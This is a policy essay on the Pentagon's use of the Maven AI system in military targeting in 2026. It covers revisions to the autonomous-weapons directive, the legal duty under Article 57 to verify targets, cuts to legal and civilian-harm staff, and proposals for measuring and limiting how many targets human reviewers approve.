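On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The deadline was 90 days, or early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). By early December the press did not appear to have reported a new version.

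Congress may write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee has approved legislation that would require human judgment and make the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The records could matter more than the requirement for human judgment, because an investigator could use them to reconstruct what a reviewer had seen.

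Joint targeting doctrine covers Maven's work more directly, and the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new edition describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

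Such a system could carry the same risk as the veto systems in the drone experiments, because strikes might go ahead if reviewers ran out of time. The passage appears in a chapter on the future, so it doesn't authorize such a system today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The edition also adds material on reducing civilian harm and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI, but doesn't supply them. The latest public edition is still the one from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the procedures for vetting and validating a target have changed since then.

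### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies regardless of what software a headquarters uses. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target isn't civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition appears in a weapons treaty that the United States has joined.

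A small staff makes this definition awkward to apply. When 20 people make a thousand decisions an hour, each officer has 72 seconds per target and can't call another agency about a building. But the commander could have made the call practicable by keeping more reviewers or attacking fewer targets. If only the officer's circumstances counted, a commander could weaken the legal duty by cutting staff.

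Article 57 is better read as also covering the commander's decisions about staffing and pace, because it binds those who plan attacks as well as those who approve each one. Military lawyers can reasonably reply that the law doesn't require any particular number of analysts or satellites, and that no headquarters has as many as it would like.

In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a position between these two. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, but has some discretion over which resources to use. It also thought that one mistake need not show that precautions were generally inadequate, and it recommended against investigating the bombing of the Chinese embassy. The committee's report isn't a court ruling, but if it is right,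 how reliably a headquarters catches bad targets overall is relevant legal evidence, and so is a failure to keep a record of this.

Who creates the urgency should also matter. A commander facing a launcher that is about to fire has little time for review, while an attacker who chooses the date of a first strike has more control over the time available. The attacker may still have a legitimate military reason to move fast, such as surprise, but that doesn't explain why the staff couldn't have checked a fixed building the week before.

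Better software can make the duty to verify targets stricter. When comparing 10,000 target files with recent images would have taken analysts years, a headquarters could plausibly say that the check wasn't practicable. That excuse is much weaker if a program can do a first pass overnight.

### The two memoranda of 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, a secondary title the Pentagon has used since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The strategy tells the department's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It doesn't explain whether "alignment" means AI systems behaving as intended or offices agreeing with each other.

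One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's AI office must report monthly on how quickly all seven projects deploy their tools and how long operations take with them. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and each system's continued funding will depend largely on these measures. A tool that lets a cell process more targets would probably do well on every measure, but one that leads officers to reject more targets would do well only if the AI office counted a prevented mistake as an effect on the mission.

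The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. This power seems intended to get software into use, and nothing in the strategy suggests that the board may waive the checks on a particular target. But Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the Senate committee's text has some practical importance.

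Hegseth also wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. This could give staff more accurate tools, but it would make review harder in one respect. Officers learn from experience which mistakes a model tends to make, such as taking fuel trucks for launchers in snow. If the model changes every few months, some of that knowledge goes out of date, and officers may not know which part.

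The strategy calls for plans to recruit people with AI skills. Its unclassified text sets no staffing level for targeting or planning cells and doesn't require a person to review a machine's recommendation. The strategy's classified annex could cover either.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the second memorandum on 9 March 2026. It made Maven a program of record, a permanent program with its own line in the budget, and Feinberg wanted the change complete by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo, he aimed to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the plan to connect the military's sensors and weapons.

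Maven's new status could help reviewers. Feinberg wrote that it would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it wasn't a program of record, and that the new status would push the services to provide it. If the Pentagon publishes the test results, they could also supply the accuracy figures that the public debate lacks.

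Meanwhile, Maven's use keeps growing. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to extend access at regional headquarters. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. Officials also say Maven processes some 6 million pages of text a day. A person who read one page a minute for 12 hours would get through 720, so checking everything would take more than 8,000 readers. In practice, people check the summaries or the few pages a summary cites.

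The time limits in these official texts are nearly all maximums:

| Text | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| January AI strategy | 30 days | Putting a newly released AI model into use |
| January AI strategy | 7 days | Justifying a refusal to give the AI office data |
| President's June memorandum | 90 days | Rewriting Directive 3000.09 |
| September counter-drone memo | 10 days | Legal review of a counter-drone weapon |
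| Directive 3000.09 | None | Human review of a target |
| Article 57 | None | Verification of a target |

The counter-drone memo, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it. But it shows that the Pentagon now worries about officials wrongly rejecting requests. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation, and the rejection then goes to a central task force. If approving a request takes less paperwork than rejecting it, a busy official will tend to approve it. Applying the same rule to targets would discourage reviewers from rejecting them.

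### The reviewers outside the cell

A headquarters that keeps a cell of 20 people relies on lawyers, civilian-harm specialists and database analysts who work elsewhere. The Pentagon began to cut or reassign people in all three professions in 2025, though the department-wide numbers don't show how many of them worked on targets.

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he didn't want roadblocks to the president's orders. That September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, though many of them would have come from courts-martial or other work unrelated to targeting. The dismissals may have affected review more than the loan did, because a junior lawyer who objects to a strike now has reason to wonder whether superiors will call the objection a roadblock.

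Under a 2022 action plan, the Pentagon placed the civilian-harm specialists in its headquarters and created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to gather lessons and support commanders. Congress wrote the center into law the same year. In March 2025 newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close both the center and the policy office that directed the work. Abolishing the center would take an act of Congress, but the Pentagon can leave it open with very few staff.

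A small cut in numbers can remove most of this kind of review. Suppose a command has ten specialists and 1,000 targets to check in a 12-hour day. Each target gets about seven minutes. With one specialist left, each target gets 43 seconds, unless the specialist spends seven minutes on each of 100 targets and skips the other 900. Officials familiar with the Minab investigation named cuts to these teams as one of several causes of the strike. The new doctrine's material on civilian harm will be of limited use if few people remain to apply it.

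The analysts who maintain target files and no-strike lists are harder to count, because many work for intelligence agencies that keep their staffing secret. The only broad official figure is for the Pentagon's civilian workforce. In February 2025, the Pentagon said it would cut that workforce by 5 to 8 percent, starting with about 5,400 probationary employees, citing efficiency and military readiness.

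Hiring freezes and resignations don't affect every team equally. An 8 percent cut spread evenly would take about half a person from a team of six. But if two of the six analysts leave and nobody replaces them, a yearly check of 10,000 database entries takes 18 months. The delay causes no problems that anyone would notice in peacetime, so database work is an easy place to save money.

### Measuring review

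Maven could log how long each reviewer had a file open, which evidence they looked at and whether they accepted the target. The times would show if a cell was approving buildings in 20 seconds, but a long time wouldn't prove that a review was careful, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

Rejection rates are also ambiguous on their own. If reviewers reject 2 percent of targets, either the software is very good or the reviewers are accepting almost everything. Planting known errors in the queue would help to tell these apart. A headquarters would plant some correct targets too, and then calculate the share of real recommendations that are wrong:

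e = (r − f) / (c − f)

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, r is the share of real recommendations that reviewers reject, c is the share of planted errors they catch, and f is the share of planted correct targets they wrongly reject. If reviewers reject 5 percent of real recommendations, catch 70 percent of the planted errors and wrongly reject 2 percent of the planted correct targets, then about 4.4 percent of recommendations are wrong, and about 13 wrong targets get through for every thousand recommendations.

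That estimate would be more useful to a commander than the number of decisions per hour. Measuring the catch rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 planted errors, or four for each member of a cell of 20. The main weakness is that planted errors that are easy to catch would make the reviewers look too good, and realistic errors can be hard to create. Imitating a former barracks that now houses families takes much more effort than inserting a fake launcher.

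Reporting staffing alongside every efficiency claim would be even easier. An official who says that 20 people did the work of 2,000 could also say who supported the 20, how many targets they considered, how many they rejected and how many errors they missed. Most of these numbers would be safe to publish for an exercise. Congress could ask for them when it approves Maven's budget, and the Pentagon's AI office could add the number of errors caught to the measures it already has to report.

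### Changing how review works

A throughput limit would cap the number of targets for a given number of reviewers. Suppose every target needs two ten-minute checks and reviewers spend at most 70 percent of their time checking. Twenty reviewers on duty could then handle 42 targets an hour, or about 1,000 a day, which matches the pace of the first day of the war with Iran. A limit that strict would still allow a very large campaign, though the reviews would take about 40 people in two shifts, and rejected candidates would count toward the limit.

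A fixed limit could fail badly during a surprise attack, so it would be better to let the commander exceed it with a signed explanation. Deciding to hurry would then require some paperwork, whereas the counter-drone memo requires it for a decision to refuse.

A second check is worth doing for high-risk targets if the second reviewer works from different evidence and doesn't see the first reviewer's answer. Deciding which targets are high-risk is difficult. If staff go by the label in the database, a school listed as a barracks won't get a second check. They could instead require one for any building that is in a town and has a file more than a year old, whatever its label.

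Rechecking old entries would probably prevent more mistakes like the one at Minab than any of the other proposals. The simplest way is to give each entry an expiry date, after which nobody can put the target on a strike list until an analyst has compared the entry with a recent image. Analysts under pressure might renew entries without looking, so the system should record which image they used and when the satellite took it. A small team could start with the sites where software has found new construction nearby.

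### The cost of delay

Officers reasonably object that a launcher may fire at a base or drive away while a cell checks it a second time. If it later kills soldiers, those deaths matter as much as deaths from a mistaken strike. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth accordingly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of acting.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the target. Suppose that 5 percent of the targets recommended as launchers are something else, and that a five-minute check catches 70 percent of these errors. The check then prevents a mistaken strike 3.5 percent of the time. If a real launcher has a 10 percent chance of escaping in those five minutes, the delay lets one escape 9.5 percent of the time. The check is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike is at least 2.7 times as bad as letting a launcher go. The commander should usually check a target beside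 a village but fire on one in an empty field, where a mistake would probably destroy a wreck or a decoy.

A building is almost certain to still be there after the check, so even a check that rarely finds anything may be worth five minutes. Directive 3000.09 already varies its requirements with urgency in a similar way. It waives senior approval for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones.

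The objection is stronger for the first hours of a war. Destroying air defenses and launchers before the enemy can move them saves aircrews, and a headquarters that spreads its strikes over a week to allow more review would lose that advantage. But an attacker chooses when to start, so it can recheck the fixed targets beforehand without losing surprise. A country attacked first has to fight with the reviewers and target files it already has.
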